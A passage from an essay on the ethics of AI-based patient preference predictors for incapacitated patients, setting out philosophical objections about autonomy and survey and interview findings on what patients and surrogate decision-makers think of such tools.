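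The neural network had an advantage because every choice compared patients on the same features. Language models can read emails and medical notes, which lack that uniform structure, but in this test they learned little from a person's choices even when the data were structured. So combining scattered evidence could escape the dilemma, but nobody has shown that a language model can do it well enough for medical decisions. A direct test would use people whose records never state their wishes outright, and would compare the personalised predictor with a population model and with relatives who had read the retriever's excerpts.

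### A correct prediction is not a decision

Some philosophers would say that even if a model could predict treatment choices perfectly, following its predictions wouldn't fully respect the patient's autonomy, meaning her right to run her own life. Funer and Hempeler base their version of this objection on Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that writing an advance directive is itself a choice, not just evidence of what someone would choose. Similarly, an assistant's correct prediction that Ana would sign a contract doesn't mean she has signed it.

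Marco Annoni argues that autonomy requires the patient to have expressed the preference through some act of self-determination. On this view, even the retriever often fails to meet the requirement, because a patient may reveal an attitude in a remark to a friend without deciding anything. Marchegiani replies that some messages record decisions, for instance when someone discusses organ donation with a friend and concludes that they want to be a donor.

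Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences, but they think autonomy can be respected to different degrees. They agree that a clear advance directive should take priority over a prediction. Without a directive, a relative's guess is no more the patient's own decision than a model's prediction is. The objection that predictions don't fully respect autonomy is therefore a good reason to help more people write directives, but it gives little reason to prefer a relative's prediction to a more accurate one from a model.

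The defenders also report a suggestion that avoids much of the objection. While the person can still decide, the predictor would draft an advance directive for them to correct and approve. The result would be their own decision, though the draft could influence it, as predicted ratings influenced people's opinions of films. Their approval would mean less if they accepted whatever the model wrote.

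### What patients and surrogates want

Most patients seem to like the idea of a predictor. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people by Wendler and colleagues. In that survey, 78.9% said they would want a predictor to play a part in treatment decisions if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% said they would not.

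Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. One woman who had long made decisions for her husband called it a road map and preferred it to starting with a blank sheet of paper. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would choose.

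The surrogates wanted to decide for themselves how to use the prediction, even if the patient would have wanted something else. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. The interviews were about the population predictor, not the personalised one. Clinicians had put the participants in touch with the researchers, so surrogates in general may be less enthusiastic.

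These views fit Rid and Wendler's weaker proposed uses better than the strong default, which could overrule a surrogate. Greater accuracy might make the conflict worse. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the personalised predictor worked as well as its supporters hope, surrogates and doctors might have a moral or even legal duty to follow it, including when they believed something else would be better for the patient.

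A predictor might also make the decision easier or harder for the surrogate to live with. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which a third of surrogates who made decisions in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made decisions at the end of life. If S's husband agreed to stop her feeding, a prediction that she would have wanted this might relieve some of his guilt. If he believed the prediction was wrong, he would have to defy it or act against his own judgment of what his wife would have wanted.
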